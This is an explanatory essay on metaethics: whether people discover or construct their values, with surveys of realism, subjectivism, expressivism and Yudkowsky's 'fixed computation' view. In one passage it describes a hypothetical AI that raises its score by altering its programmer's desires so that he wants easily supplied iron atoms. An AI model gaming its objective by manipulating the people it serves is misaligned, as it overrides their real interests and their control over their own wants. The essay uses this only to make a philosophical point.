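# Whether the content of human values is a fact that people only partly know

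## What the claim says and which views accept it

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether people discover what is valuable or create it. Some hold that there is a correct answer to what a person or humanity values, and that people know it only in part. Others hold that people construct their values, or that many questions of value have no answer. This dispute belongs to metaethics, the branch of philosophy that asks what judgements about right, wrong and value are about, and whether anything makes them true.

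A hypothetical lawyer, Marta, spends eighteen years working towards a partnership at her firm. When friends ask what matters to her, she says the legal work, and she means it. Then she falls ill and spends four months at home. To her surprise, she doesn't miss the cases, but she does miss taking the trainees through their drafts on Thursday afternoons. She leaves the firm to teach, and tells her sister that teaching was what she had cared about all along, but she had been too busy to notice.

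People say this sort of thing often and it sounds harmless, but it commits Marta to quite a lot. If she is right, then there was something to notice during those eighteen years, and her own sincere answer was wrong. Her sister might reply that the illness changed her, or that before the illness there was no answer either way. Widened from Marta to people in general, the claim has four parts:

1. There is an answer to what the person values.
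2. The answer does not depend on what the person currently thinks it is.
3. The answer covers every question of value or, on a weaker version, only some of them.
4. People can learn part of the answer but not all of it.

Someone can accept some of these and reject others. If the sister thinks the illness changed Marta, she can still agree that there was an answer before it, and think that Marta had it right at the time. Someone else might be sure that Marta cared about teaching but doubt that there is any answer to whether she cared about it more than about her garden. There could also be an answer that nobody will ever find.

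Here, a person's values are the things that person cares about for their own sake, including moral convictions. A salary doesn't count, because it is a means to other things, and neither does a craving for coffee, because it is a passing want. A question is determinate if it has a definite answer, whether or not anyone can find it. For example, the question of whether a fountain held an odd or even number of coins at noon yesterday is determinate, even if nobody counted them.

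An answer is independent of a person's opinion if what they now believe or say about it does not settle it. A stronger condition is independence of attitudes, which requires that nobody's desires, judgements or reactions settle the answer, including the reactions a perfectly informed and rational person would have. Marta's love of teaching is an attitude, so no fact about what she loves can be independent of attitudes. Such a fact can still be independent of her opinion, since by her own account she spent eighteen years believing something else.

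### What people mean by "objective"

The word "objective" causes a lot of confusion in this debate because people use it to mean at least three things: independent of opinion, independent of all attitudes, and the same for everyone.

Richard Joyce's *Moral Anti-Realism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compares two facts about a diamond. It is made of carbon, whatever anyone thinks. It is also worth $1,000, but it would be worth more if everybody thought it was. An owner who believes his diamond would fetch $50 is still wrong, because the price depends on what people in general are willing to pay, not on his opinion alone.

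Whether morality is the same for everyone is also a separate question from whether it depends on anyone's attitudes. Joyce's *Moral Objectivity and Moral Relativism*, a supplement to that Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, gives the example of height. John may be tall for a man and short for a basketball player, so tallness is relative to a comparison group, but thinking that he is tall does not make him tall. If "good" meant "Caesar approves of it", the same things would be good for everyone, but their goodness would depend on one man's attitudes. Joyce reports that many studies of whether ordinary people believe in objective morality seem to measure whether people think morality is the same for everyone.

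If Marta is right about herself, the fact that she cared about teaching is objective only in the sense that it did not depend on her opinion about it. It still depends on her attitudes, and her sister need not have cared about teaching. Showing that people can be mistaken about their own values would not, by itself, show that anything is valuable independently of the people who value it.

Independence of attitudes is hard to define exactly. Classical utilitarians think the right act is the one that produces the most happiness. Happiness is a state of mind, so their theory makes rightness depend on minds, yet few people would describe it as "thinking makes it so". Joyce discusses a definition by Elizabeth Tropman (2018) meant to handle such cases. On her definition, a moral fact is not objective if it depends *only* on some actual or hypothetical agent's beliefs or feelings about whether a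 thing has the moral property, or on that agent's feelings about the thing itself. Utilitarianism then counts as objective, because the rightness of an act also depends on how much happiness the alternatives would have produced.

Gideon Rosen (1994) examined a series of attempts to define objectivity and concluded that there was nothing to discuss. Independence from people's opinions is easier to define, which is one good reason to distinguish it from objectivity.

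### One person's values and "human values"

"Human values" can mean what nearly everybody happens to care about, such as the safety of their own children. It can also mean what people would agree on if they thought for long enough, or what is worth caring about for any human being. The claim differs with each meaning, and evidence for one version may not support the others.

A fact about what each person values doesn't establish a fact about what people value collectively. Suppose Marta values candour above peace in the family, and her brother ranks them the other way. Each has a definite ranking, but the two together have none unless someone supplies a rule for combining their values, and that rule would need a defence. So anyone who draws conclusions about humanity from cases like Marta's needs a further argument.

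The claim is also ambiguous between what a person values and what is worth valuing. Marta could be right that she loved teaching all along and still wonder whether it deserved her love. Her biography is relevant to what she loved, but metaethical theories are mostly about what is worth loving. They differ on how closely the two are connected.

### The main views

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of anyone's attitudes. Joyce calls this "robust" realism, to distinguish it from a "minimal" realism on which moral claims aim at truth and sometimes achieve it, whatever makes them true. Naturalist realists think that moral facts fit into the world as science describes it, and non-naturalist realists think they do not. Gloor (2020), in *Sequence on moral anti-realism*, points out that people define realism in two ways. One definition concerns what speakers mean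 when they make moral claims. The other assumes that the claims refer to a reality independent of the speaker, and concerns whether any of them are true.

Idealising subjectivism is the view that something is valuable for a person because that person would value it after an idealising process, such as learning all the relevant facts and reasoning carefully about them. On some accounts, what is good for a person is what an ideal adviser, an improved version of that person, would want for them. Realists can agree that a fully informed person would value the right things, but they think the person would value those things because they are valuable, which reverses the subjectivist's order of explanation.

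Constructivism is the view that truths about value are those that follow from the standpoint of someone who already values things. John Rawls brought the term into moral theory in lectures he gave in 1980. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) describes Christine Korsgaard's distinction between two ways of believing that moral questions have correct answers. "Substantive" realists think that good procedures for answering moral questions track facts that were there already. Korsgaard, a "procedural" realist, thinks that moral questions have answers because there are correct procedures for reaching them. She starts from what any rational agent must accept in order to value anything, while other constructivists start from whatever a particular person happens to value.

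Expressivism is the view that moral judgements express attitudes such as approval and do not describe facts. In an early version from 1936, A. J. Ayer compared "Stealing money is wrong" to saying "Stealing money!!" in a disapproving tone of voice. Simon Blackburn's more recent "quasi-realism" is an attempt to justify ordinary talk of moral truth, and even the claim that stealing would be wrong whatever we felt about it, without adding moral facts to the world. Joyce raises the worry that if the attempt succeeds completely, it becomes hard to say how the result differs from realism.

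Error theorists agree with realists that moral judgements are attempts to state truths, but they think these judgements are never true. John Mackie, who coined the term "error theory" in 1977, argued that moral talk commits people to the existence of objective demands, and that there are no such demands. Joyce compares this with an atheist's view of religion, in which believers mean to state facts about God but there are no such facts.

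An expressivist or an error theorist can accept everything Marta tells her sister. Her caring about teaching is a fact about her psychology, and neither view rules out such facts. The disagreement begins when she adds that teaching is a *good* thing to care about. The table applies the four parts of the claim to questions about what is right or valuable.

| View | Is there an answer? | Is it independent of present opinion? | Does it cover every question? | Can people learn part of it? |
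|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | Yes, to some moral questions at least | Yes, and of all attitudes too | Realists can say either | Needs a separate argument |
| Idealising subjectivism | Yes, wherever the idealising process has a result | Yes, but it depends on idealised attitudes | Only if the process settles every question | Yes, if people can work out roughly what they would value |
| Constructivism | Yes, wherever something follows from the standpoint | Yes, because people can misjudge what follows | Only if the standpoint settles every question | Yes, by reasoning from the standpoint |
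| Expressivism | No fact for judgements to describe, though quasi-realists still speak of truth | Only in the quasi-realist's sense | Depends on how far talk of truth extends | People can improve their attitudes by their own standards |
| Error theory | No moral claim is true | Does not arise | No | No moral truths to learn, though plenty of psychological ones |

The realist's entry in the last column may look surprisingly weak, since realists often want to add that people have justified access to the moral facts. But as Joyce points out, realism alone does not imply this. If a fact does not depend on our minds, all of us could be wrong about it, so wanting moral facts to be objective is in some tension with wanting a guarantee that we know them. A comparable case in mathematics is the claim that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. Nobody has yet proved it, but as Justin Clarke-Doane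 remarks in the Mindscape podcast interview *Justin Clarke-Doane on Mathematics, Morality, Objectivity, and Reality*, we don't get to decide whether it is true.

### Reflective equilibrium

The best-known method in moral philosophy for learning some of the content of human values is reflective equilibrium, which Rawls made famous. A person starts with some general principles and some judgements about particular cases, and adjusts them to each other until they fit together.

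Suppose Marta's brother believes one should never lie, but is also certain that it would be right to lie to a violent man who wants to know where his wife is hiding. He can't keep both beliefs, and he is surer about the case, so he weakens the principle to allow lying when the truth would cause harm. But this would also allow him to lie to a patient whose diagnosis will distress her, which seems wrong to him, so he narrows the exception to harm that somebody intends to do. Sometimes he revises a judgement instead. He had always thought it fine to praise a friend's terrible cooking, but his new principle forbids it, and he now trusts the principle enough to stop. When none of his beliefs conflict, he has reached equilibrium, at least until a new case creates another conflict.

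Philosophers with very different metaethical views can all use this method, but they disagree about the status of the equilibrium it produces. Realists treat the equilibrium as evidence about an independent answer, so the brother's beliefs could fit together well and still be false. Some idealising subjectivists think an answer is correct because a person would accept it in equilibrium under good enough conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some constructivists use the method to say which moral principles are justified. If being correct just means being accepted in equilibrium under good enough conditions, then a person who has reached that equilibrium can't still be wrong about the answer.

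### What philosophers believe

PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical research, ran the latest large survey of philosophers in October and November 2020. It invited 7,685 philosophers, most in English-speaking countries and the rest publishing in English, and 1,785 completed the questionnaire. According to its *Survey Results*, 62% of the 1,719 who answered the question on moral realism accepted or leaned towards realism, and 26% accepted or leaned towards anti-realism.

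A more detailed question went to fewer people, and 1,024 answered it. Naturalist realism got 32%, non-naturalism 27%, constructivism 21%, expressivism 11% and error theory 5%, while 18% gave some other response. Respondents could pick more than one view, so the figures total more than 100%. Idealising subjectivism was not on the list, and these totals don't show which answers its supporters chose.

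These questions were about morality, and the respondents were much less confident about other kinds of value. On aesthetic value, 44% favoured "objective" and 41% "subjective". On the meaning of life, the PhilPapers figures were 33% for "subjective", 32% for "objective" and 16% for "nonexistent". Evidently, at least some philosophers who think moral questions have objective answers do not think the same about beauty or the meaning of life.

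## Mistakes about one's own values, and values as a fixed question

Marta's story depends on the idea that people can be wrong about what they care about. Philosophers who think there is a correct answer to what people value can build an argument on it:

1. People are sometimes mistaken about what they value.
2. A mistake needs a standard, and the person's present opinion can't be that standard.
3. The standard is a fact about the person's values.

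If all of this is right, there is a fact about what a person values that doesn't depend on what they think they value. But each step in the argument is less certain than it seems.

### Which mistakes are about values?

A sceptic will say that most supposed mistakes about values are really mistakes about something else. Idealising subjectivists often motivate their view with cases in which somebody's attitudes seem to be in error. Here are eight of them:

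- A man dotes on his new puppy and takes it to the park to make it happy. The puppy is a robot that feels nothing.
- A woman campaigns passionately for a cause. Without realising it, she took it up to impress a friend.
- A woman wants to raise the average happiness of the population. If she saw what this implies in some unusual cases, she would switch to total happiness.
- A man is about to spend $10,000 on a grand piano. He knows that a malaria charity could probably save several lives with the money, but he has never really pictured it.
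- A boulder has pinned a man's hand, and he will die unless he cuts the hand off. He can't bring himself to want to.
- A traveller prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York.
- A man thinks he must ruin an expensive suit to save a drowning child. He also thinks he may buy such a suit when the money could save a child far away, and that the two cases don't differ in any way that matters.
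- A woman wants a colleague to fail and suffer, and wishes she didn't want it.

The puppy's owner is wrong only about the puppy. He wants to make a conscious animal happy, and trips to the park don't do that, so his mistake is about means and his values can stay as they were. The man under the boulder presumably knows that he would rather live than keep his hand, but fear stops him from giving it up. The woman who resents her colleague knows about her spite and what she thinks of it, so she has a conflict but nothing to discover about her values.

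I'm less sure what to say about the piano.

The buyer already has the figures. If picturing the children changed his mind, that might show he had cared about them more than he realised. But picturing himself at the keyboard every evening might change it back. It isn't obvious which picture would reveal his values and which would only sway him.

The campaigner is the best example of a mistake about values. She thinks she cares about the cause for its own sake, but it may only be a means to her friend's good opinion. How her interest began doesn't prove this, since people often take things up to impress a friend and end up loving them. What she would do if the friend moved abroad matters more. If she would lose interest within a month, she was wrong about what she valued. If she would carry on, she does value the cause, and learning how her interest began might lead her to change but wouldn't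 show that she had been wrong.

The same test helps assess the claim by Marta's sister that the illness changed her. If, before the illness, Marta never cancelled a Thursday afternoon with the trainees but happily handed cases to colleagues, that is evidence that she already cared about teaching. If she cancelled whenever a case got busy, that supports her sister's claim.

In the remaining cases, people's attitudes conflict. Suppose the traveller has a ticket to Los Angeles and will pay $20 for any swap she prefers. She swaps it for a ticket to San Francisco, then one to New York, then one to Los Angeles, and ends up where she started with $60 less. The man with the suit holds three beliefs that can't all be true. The woman who favours average happiness has a principle that conflicts with her own judgements, since it implies that adding a happy person makes the world worse if everyone else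 is slightly happier than that person.

So people do make mistakes about what they value, though fewer than the list suggests. The conflicts show that the person has gone wrong somewhere, but not where.

### Mistakes without moral facts

A person can be wrong about a question of value only if the standard for a right answer is something other than their current opinion. That standard may not have to be a fact. Expressivists, who hold that moral judgements express attitudes, have tried to explain moral error without moral facts.

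Bex-Priestley (2018), in *Error and the Limits of Quasi-Realism*, explains why it is difficult to make sense of doubt about one's own moral views. Someone who says "I think grass is green, but I might be mistaken" means that their belief may not match reality. But if thinking that stealing is wrong is just disapproving of it, there is nothing for the disapproval to match, so it is unclear what someone means by "I think stealing is wrong, but I might be mistaken."

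Simon Blackburn answered in 1998 that they are worried about whether their opinion would survive improvement. He admires qualities such as information, imagination and coherence, and he knows that people who lack them form bad opinions. He says it would be "unpardonably smug" to think he was the exception. On this account, when Marta's brother wonders whether he is wrong about lying to the patient, he fears that he would drop his view if he were better informed or more sensitive. He is judging his present opinion about lying by his own idea of improvement.

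Egan (2007), in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error*, objects that Blackburn's account fails for a person's deepest views. He calls a belief stable if the believer would keep it through every change they would regard as an improvement. A person is fundamentally mistaken if they have a stable moral belief that is false. On Blackburn's account, to think that one of my beliefs might be false is to think that some improvement would make me give it up. No improvement would make me give up a stable belief, so his account implies that I can't be fundamentally mistaken.

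Other people can be fundamentally mistaken, though. Philosophers sometimes imagine a perfectly consistent Caligula who wants to maximise the suffering of others, and who would keep this aim through every change he would consider an improvement. An expressivist can say that Caligula's stable belief is false, because they disagree with him about what counts as an improvement. So each expressivist has a guarantee against a kind of error that everyone else can make, which looks like the smugness Blackburn wanted to avoid. *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken* (Ridge 2015) reports that Derek Parfit and Thomas Scanlon both thought versions of this objection were especially telling against expressivism.

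Blackburn replied that Egan had confused changes that *are* improvements with changes that a person would *regard* as improvements. A belief might survive every change of the second kind and still be false, because the person might be a poor judge of what counts as an improvement. But Sebastian Köhler pointed out that Blackburn still hadn't said what state of mind someone is in when they think "I might be wrong in a way I would never recognise". Expressivists need to say this because they explain what moral sentences mean by the states of mind they express.

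Ridge thinks Egan's argument confuses "would" with "could". Someone can believe that their opposition to torture would survive every improvement while admitting that it might not, just as they can expect a train to arrive while admitting that it might break down. Only a person who is *certain* that a belief would survive has to rule out error, and that person is already smug, whether or not expressivism is true. This reply works only if expressivists can explain what it means to be more or less confident in a moral claim, which Ridge acknowledges is disputed. Beddor, in *Fallibility for Expressivists*, likewise takes "I might be mistaken" to express moral uncertainty, and so has to explain what moral uncertainty is if there are no moral facts to be uncertain about.

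Bex-Priestley thinks the problem remains even for people who are certain of nothing. Expressivists still have to accept that *if* one of their own judgements is stable, it is true, which a realist can deny. Bex-Priestley accepts this and argues that it is harmless. He can doubt any of his moral judgements, including the ones he holds most firmly, but he can't coherently think that his false judgements are beyond correction.

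Others try to remove the asymmetry between oneself and other people. In *Gibbardian Humility*, Lenman (2014) argues that quasi-realists can be as humble in moral conversation as they expect others to be. Gamester (2021) appeals to indeterminacy in fundamental disagreements between reasonable outlooks.

Bex-Priestley's position seems the most convincing, since the guarantee he accepts doesn't tell anyone which of their present views are true. If he is right, a mistake needs a standard beyond present opinion, but a person's own ideas about improvement can provide it. The argument from error then doesn't establish moral realism. It gives stronger support to the claim that there is a fact about what Marta cares about, which even expressivists accept.

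### One standard or several?

Every mistake about one's own values might be a mistake by some standard, without there being one standard for all of them. For example, the campaigner misreads her own motives, while the man with the suit contradicts himself.

The traveller can break her circle of preferences in three ways, each of which leaves her with a consistent ranking. If she gives up preferring Los Angeles to New York, her ranking is New York, San Francisco, Los Angeles. If she gives up one of the other preferences instead, San Francisco or Los Angeles comes first. She may find on reflection that one ranking suits her best, but she can't work out which one just from knowing that her present preferences are defective.

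Bex-Priestley describes how the same thing could happen to moral views. He imagines a great hall of possible observers, arranged by how well informed and how sensitive they are. Suppose I most admire an observer called Irene. Irene might admire someone else, who admires another, and so on until the chain reaches Edna, who wouldn't change anything about herself. My inquiry ends with Edna. But the chain could go on forever, or lead back to Irene. Irene might also admire two people whose chains end at different observers, and those observers might disagree.

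The argument from error therefore shows that some answers are wrong, but not that exactly one is right. Whether a person's reflection would lead to a single answer is a separate question, and critics of idealisation doubt that it would.

### Yudkowsky's two calculators

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, proposed another source for the standard in a series of essays in 2008. He thinks people who wonder what is right have been asking a particular question all along, and that the question has an answer even though nobody can state it in full.

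*Morality as Fixed Computation* (Yudkowsky, 2008) begins with an AI whose goal is to give its programmer what he wants. The AI scores 20 points for supplying 20 units of something he wants weakly, and 60 points for supplying 30 units of something he wants strongly. If the thing he wants weakly is hard to get, the AI can score more by changing him so that he strongly wants iron atoms, and then supplying iron atoms. Hardly anyone would welcome this future, even though the programmer gets exactly what he wants. So people judge a future by more than whether the people in it get what they want.

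Yudkowsky then compares two calculators. When someone presses "2", "+" and "3", the first calculates the answer to "What is 2 + 3?", so it is wrong if a fault makes it display 6. The second calculates the answer to "What will this calculator display?" It can't make a mistake, because any number it displays is correct.

He thinks people are like the calculator that adds. If someone deciding what to do were only asking "What will I decide?", whatever they decided would be the right answer. But people ask questions like "What will keep my friends from getting hurt?", and a decision can be a wrong answer to that.

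In *The Meaning of Right* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines an intelligent calculator that can't inspect its own circuits. Whenever it runs, it answers a question that it can't print out, and that question is very complicated and has no simple approximation. He argues that people are in the same position, because every day they use a question they can't write down. Their question covers survival, happiness, justice, control over one's own life and much else, along with the arguments that would change their minds if they heard them.

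That essay gives an analogy for how this could work. Imagine people whose brains automatically tag every group of objects with its remainder after division by 5. A group of 17 looks to them like a group of 2, because 17 divided by 5 leaves 2. They may not know any arithmetic, and may think that "two-ishness" is a physical property like electric charge. They would be wrong about that, but still right that the group of 17 is two-ish and not three-ish. A property can depend on a calculation in someone's head and still apply to some things and not others.

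### Why "should" doesn't mean "would if fully informed"

The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that, in Yudkowsky's view, "I should do X" means "I would try to do X if I were fully informed." Yudkowsky rejected this summary because he takes "I should do X" to mean that X answers the question about people's safety, happiness and so on. What someone would try to do, even if fully informed, is still a fact about their output.

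If learning every fact would break a man's mind and leave him cruel, Ord's summary would imply that he should act cruelly. On Yudkowsky's view, a fully informed person's choices are at best evidence of what is right, just as a working calculator's display is evidence of what 2 + 3 is.

Yudkowsky makes a similar point with the example of a pill that makes people want to kill. If someone slipped him the pill, he might kill people, but killing them would still be wrong. When he says "right", he means one fixed rule for judging situations, which doesn't depend on what the speaker currently wants.

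The contrast with Ord's summary is less sharp than this suggests. Yudkowsky includes in the question all the arguments that would sway him, and he calls his present values an approximation to the morality he would have after hearing them, so hypothetical reactions are again part of the standard. An idealising subjectivist could also agree with him about the pill, by saying that the relevant reactions are those of the person as he is now, before anyone drugs him. They would still disagree about why saving a child is right. The subjectivist would say it is right because the person would endorse it after reflection, and Yudkowsky would say it is right because the child lives.

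### Doubt about values and a digit of pi

If the question of what people value has a fixed answer, doubt about values can be a kind of logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about something that known premises already determine but nobody involved has worked out. For example, someone who has never looked up the trillionth decimal digit of pi might give each digit from 0 to 9 a 10% chance, even though the definition of pi determines which digit it is.

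Now suppose they run a quick program that gets such digits right 90% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over the wrong digits, and it prints 7. In 1,000 similar cases, the true digit would be 7 about 100 times, and the program would print 7 in 90 of them. In the other 900 cases it would make 90 errors, and about 10 of those would be 7s. So 90 of the 100 printed 7s would be correct, and the person's confidence that the digit is 7 should rise from 10% to 90%, even though the digit itself has not changed.

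A good moral argument could work the same way. Marta's brother may know everything relevant about the patient, the diagnosis and the likely distress, and still not know whether to lie. If his question is fixed, a friend's argument can make him more confident of the answer without changing what the answer is. *The Meaning of Right* distinguishes this from learning ordinary facts, such as that the child on the railway track survived. A person can know all the ordinary facts and still have to work out whether what happened was right.

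The comparison with pi is imperfect because mathematicians can define pi, but the brother can't state his question. He is therefore uncertain about both the question and its answer. Some of his uncertainty about the question is about his own psychology, and arithmetic alone won't remove it.

Yudkowsky once thought that he might know nothing about morality. He later asked how, in that case, he could have rejected the rule "Do whatever Emperor Ming says". Anyone who confidently rejects that rule already knows something about what is right. This fits the claim that people partly know their values, though a sceptic could reply that rejecting a rule shows only that a person dislikes it.

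### The pebble sorters

Another of the essays, *Sorting Pebbles into Correct Heaps* (2008), is a parable about creatures who care above all about making "correct" heaps of pebbles. They can't say what makes a heap correct, but the reader notices that the correct heaps contain a prime number of pebbles. A great leader once declared 91 correct, and his followers built many heaps of that size. Centuries later the creatures realised that this was a mistake (91 is 7 × 13) and scattered the heaps. Two countries also fought a war over heaps of 1,957, which ended when a philosopher put a heap of 103 next to a heap of 19 (103 × 19 is 1,957).

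Some of the creatures' philosophers, the Heap Relativists, say that opinions about heaps merely change over time and that nothing makes a heap of 91 incorrect. The reader can see that they are wrong. The creatures learned something about their own standard when they stopped calling 91 correct, even though none of them could state it.

The parable also shows a limit of the view. Pebble sorters who ignore a drowning child to finish a heap of 103 make no mistake by their own standards. An argument about the child's life won't persuade them to help, just as a proof that 103 is prime won't persuade a human to care about the heap. Yudkowsky accepts this because he thinks there are too many possible kinds of mind for any argument to persuade them all. His view makes moral answers independent of opinion. Some moral realists also want those answers to give every intelligent being a reason to care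 about them, which his view can't do.

### Is this relativism in disguise?

In an online discussion, *Strong moral realism, meta-ethics and pseudo-questions*, several critics told Yudkowsky that he was a relativist without admitting it. He uses the word "right" for the rule that human minds happen to follow, out of all the rules a mind could follow. One critic called this chauvinism and asked why people should do what humans prefer rather than what some other species prefers.

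Yudkowsky replied that children should live because it is good for them to be alive and happy, a reason that doesn't mention human beings. Human psychology explains why people find the reason compelling, but it doesn't make saving children right. He denies that eating babies would be right if humans wanted to do it, as a relativist would have to say. He says that humans and imaginary aliens who eat babies don't disagree about morality, because the aliens have a different subject, and translating their word for it as "morality" would be an error.

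Another participant replied with a parody, in which someone could equally say that the Spanish don't disagree with us about morality, because they are talking about family, duty and honour, and the dictionary mistranslates their word for "morality". A slaveholder could say the same about abolitionists. If a speaker can treat any moral disagreement as two people talking about different subjects, nobody who disagrees with that speaker is ever wrong about morality.

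The parody is effective because Yudkowsky needs a reason to say that humans share a question with each other but not with the aliens. His reason is that human minds are very similar. He expects that many disagreements about values would disappear if people knew more and thought for longer, and he mentions working out, or "extrapolating", what they would then want. This prediction may be true, but it is empirical. If some people's questions differ from the start, then on his view they aren't mistaken by their own standards any more than the pebble sorters are.

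This is similar to Egan's objection. Yudkowsky can admit that even a person's stable answers might be wrong in a way they would never detect, as a calculator might have a fault that its own checks always miss. But on his view the person can't be wrong to ask the question they are asking, because "right" just means whatever answers it. This will not satisfy a realist who thinks that an entire species could care about the wrong things.

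### What settles which question it is

Everything so far assumes that a person is trying to answer one definite question. A calculator's question is easy to identify because its makers meant it to add, so they can call it a fault if it displays 14 for 7 + 8. But nobody designed the human brain with a purpose that could settle which of its responses are faults, and Yudkowsky doesn't think people should do whatever evolution built them to do. So if Marta's brother recoils from lying to the patient, it is unclear whether that reaction is part of his question or a fault in how he answers it.

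The pebble sorters face the same difficulty. They have accepted heaps of 13, 23, 29 and 103, and have rejected 91 and 1,957. These verdicts fit the rule that a heap is correct if its size is prime. They also fit the rule that a heap is correct if no number from 2 to 19, other than the heap's own size, divides it exactly. The rules first differ at 529 (23 × 23), which is incorrect under the first rule but correct under the second. If nobody has ever made a heap on which the rules differ, past verdicts don't show which rule is right.

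The creatures' reactions to arguments might help show what they value. The philosopher ended the war by showing two heaps whose sizes multiply to the disputed number. If the creatures would find two heaps of 23 equally persuasive against a heap of 529, that is evidence that they care about primes. But they have no reactions to heaps that are too large for any of them to count or think about. This is close to Saul Kripke's puzzle about what makes it true that someone is following one rule and not another that matches it in every case so far.

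For human values, Yudkowsky recommends examining each part of one's outlook with the help of all the rest, and discarding whatever fails. He admits that this is circular but doesn't think anyone can do better. Two people with the same starting point could do this carefully and discard different things. He allows for this when he says that his present values approximate an ideal only as far as the process of working it out is coherent. If several questions fit a person's brain equally well, they may all have the same answer about torturing someone for fun but different answers about lying to the patient. In that case, the person's values might not settle whether to lie, though they would settle whether torture is wrong.

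## What a person would value after ideal reflection

A doctor who can't decide whether to lie to a patient might ask himself what he would think if he knew more about how patients take bad news, imagined the conversation in detail and gave it another week. Most people would call that a sensible way to look for the answer. Idealising subjectivists go further and say that an answer is right for him because of what he would value at the end of such a process.

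The view fits into one sentence:

*X is valuable for a person if and only if, and because, that person would value X after an idealising process.*

"If and only if" means that X is valuable in every case where the improved person would value it, and in no others. Philosophers disagree about what ideal reflection includes, and about whether valuing something means wanting it, approving of it or wanting to want it.

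A realist could accept the whole sentence except "and because", since realists think the improved person recognizes what is valuable but doesn't make it valuable. This dispute goes back to Plato's *Euthyphro*, where Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. Sobel (2017) asks the same question about value in *How to be a Subjectivist*. Subjectivists answer that things are valuable because they are valued.

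The order matters when the improved person wants something odd. John Rawls imagined a man who wants to spend his time counting blades of grass. Suppose he would still want this after learning everything and thinking clearly. A realist can say that even his ideal self has failed to notice what is worth doing. A subjectivist who finds no fault in the process has to say that counting grass is good for him.

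Subjectivism would be simpler without idealisation, but it would leave no room for error. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006), a blog post, criticises the view that "X is wrong" is true for you if and only if you disapprove of X. On that view, your moral attitudes are right for you because you hold them, so you could never improve and would have no reason to reflect. Relying on people's actual desires causes similar problems. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) mentions a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, although the marriage would make her unhappy. He also imagines that he would love pineapple but doesn't want any because he has never tasted it.

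### From Firth's observer to Smith's adviser

In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), Roderick Firth proposes that an act is morally right if any ideal observer would approve of it. Such an observer knows all the non-moral facts, can imagine them all vividly, has no personal stake or attachments, and is consistent but otherwise a normal human being. The same response therefore counts for Marta and for her brother, whatever either of them cares about. This view is more a relative of idealising subjectivism than an instance of it, because the person's own attitudes play no special part.

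In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt asks which of a person's own desires would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. He called this process "cognitive psychotherapy". For example, a man might avoid all dogs because one bit him when he was four. His aversion is irrational in Brandt's sense if it would fade once he had gone over the facts about dogs often enough, and rational if it would survive, however strange it looks. Brandt wanted the test to be free of value judgements, so it excludes shaming the man out of his aversion.

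Peter Railton, in *Moral Realism* (1986), imagines a traveller called Lonnie who feels miserable in a foreign country and craves a tall glass of milk. Lonnie is homesick and, without knowing it, dehydrated. Milk would make him worse because it is hard to digest. His improved counterpart, Lonnie-Plus, has unlimited powers of thought and imagination, never chooses the wrong means to an end, and knows everything about Lonnie's body, mind, history and surroundings. Lonnie-Plus can see that clear fluids would soon help and that Lonnie wouldn't enjoy them much. Weighing all this, he might want Lonnie to want clear fluids instead of milk. If so, on Railton's account, clear fluids are good for Lonnie.

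In *Dispositional theories of value* (1999, first published in 1989), David Lewis counts something as a value if "we" would be disposed, under ideal conditions, to value it. "We" means, roughly, the speaker and people with similar dispositions. For Lewis, valuing is wanting to want, so a smoker who craves a cigarette but wishes she didn't crave it does not value smoking. Conditions are ideal when we have the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing. This is less demanding than Railton's condition because, as Sobel notes, Lewis requires perfectly accurate imagination but not knowledge of every truth. Someone wondering about life as a monk would need to imagine the silence and the early mornings accurately, but wouldn't need to know the chemistry of candle wax. Lewis calls his theory subjective because it analyses value in terms of attitudes, but he denies that our beliefs about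 value are automatically true.

Michael Smith's version grew out of a puzzle he set out in the symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989). Moral judgements seem to express beliefs, and people who make them normally have some motivation to act on them. But motivation requires desire, which is distinct from belief. The puzzle is easier to solve if a moral belief is partly a belief about what one would want under suitable conditions. Someone who believes they would want to help if they were thinking properly, but has no desire to help, is irrational by their own standards.

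In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith developed this into the view that people have reason to do what their fully rational selves would want them to do in their actual circumstances. A fully rational self has all the relevant true beliefs, no false ones, and a coherent set of desires. The coherence requirement goes beyond what Lonnie-Plus needs, which is only to know the facts and reason well about means. A fully rational self might also drop a desire because it clashes with the rest. Separately, Smith expected fully rational people to agree with each other.

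### Why the adviser gives advice and doesn't set an example

Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus would want himself to want if he were in Lonnie's position, with Lonnie's limited knowledge. This can differ from what Lonnie-Plus wants for himself, because improving people changes what they need. A doctor or a guidebook might do Lonnie a lot of good, but Lonnie-Plus has no use for either because he already knows everything they could tell him.

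Smith later made the point with an example from Gary Watson. A squash player has lost badly and is so angry that he wants to hit his opponent with his racket. If he were fully rational, he would feel no such urge and would walk across the court to shake hands. But if he tries this in his actual state, he may end up hitting his opponent. An adviser who knew about his temper would tell him to leave. The error here is what philosophers call a "conditional fallacy", in which a definition refers to what would be true under some condition but overlooks that the condition would itself change the thing being defined.

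Advice may not fully remove the difficulty. Railton admits that it may be psychologically impossible for the improved person to set aside their own desires when thinking about the ordinary person's. He compares this to a measurement problem, since asking ordinary people about their preferences can also change those preferences. He thinks this calls for caution about what someone's interests are, but doesn't show that they have none.

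### A fact that people can partly learn

If idealising subjectivism is true, claims about what is valuable for Marta are claims about how she would respond in conditions that nobody has ever been in. They can still be true or false now, just as a vase can be fragile even if nobody ever drops it. The vase's owner can learn that it is fragile from what happened to other vases.

Ordinary reflection gives Marta similar evidence. When she learns a relevant fact or imagines an option more accurately, she takes a small step towards the ideal, and any change in what she wants is a clue to what she would want if she knew still more. Her four months at home were one such step, because she found out what life without the cases was like. The step might also have misled her, since people who are ill may miss company more than work, whatever they care about when they are well.

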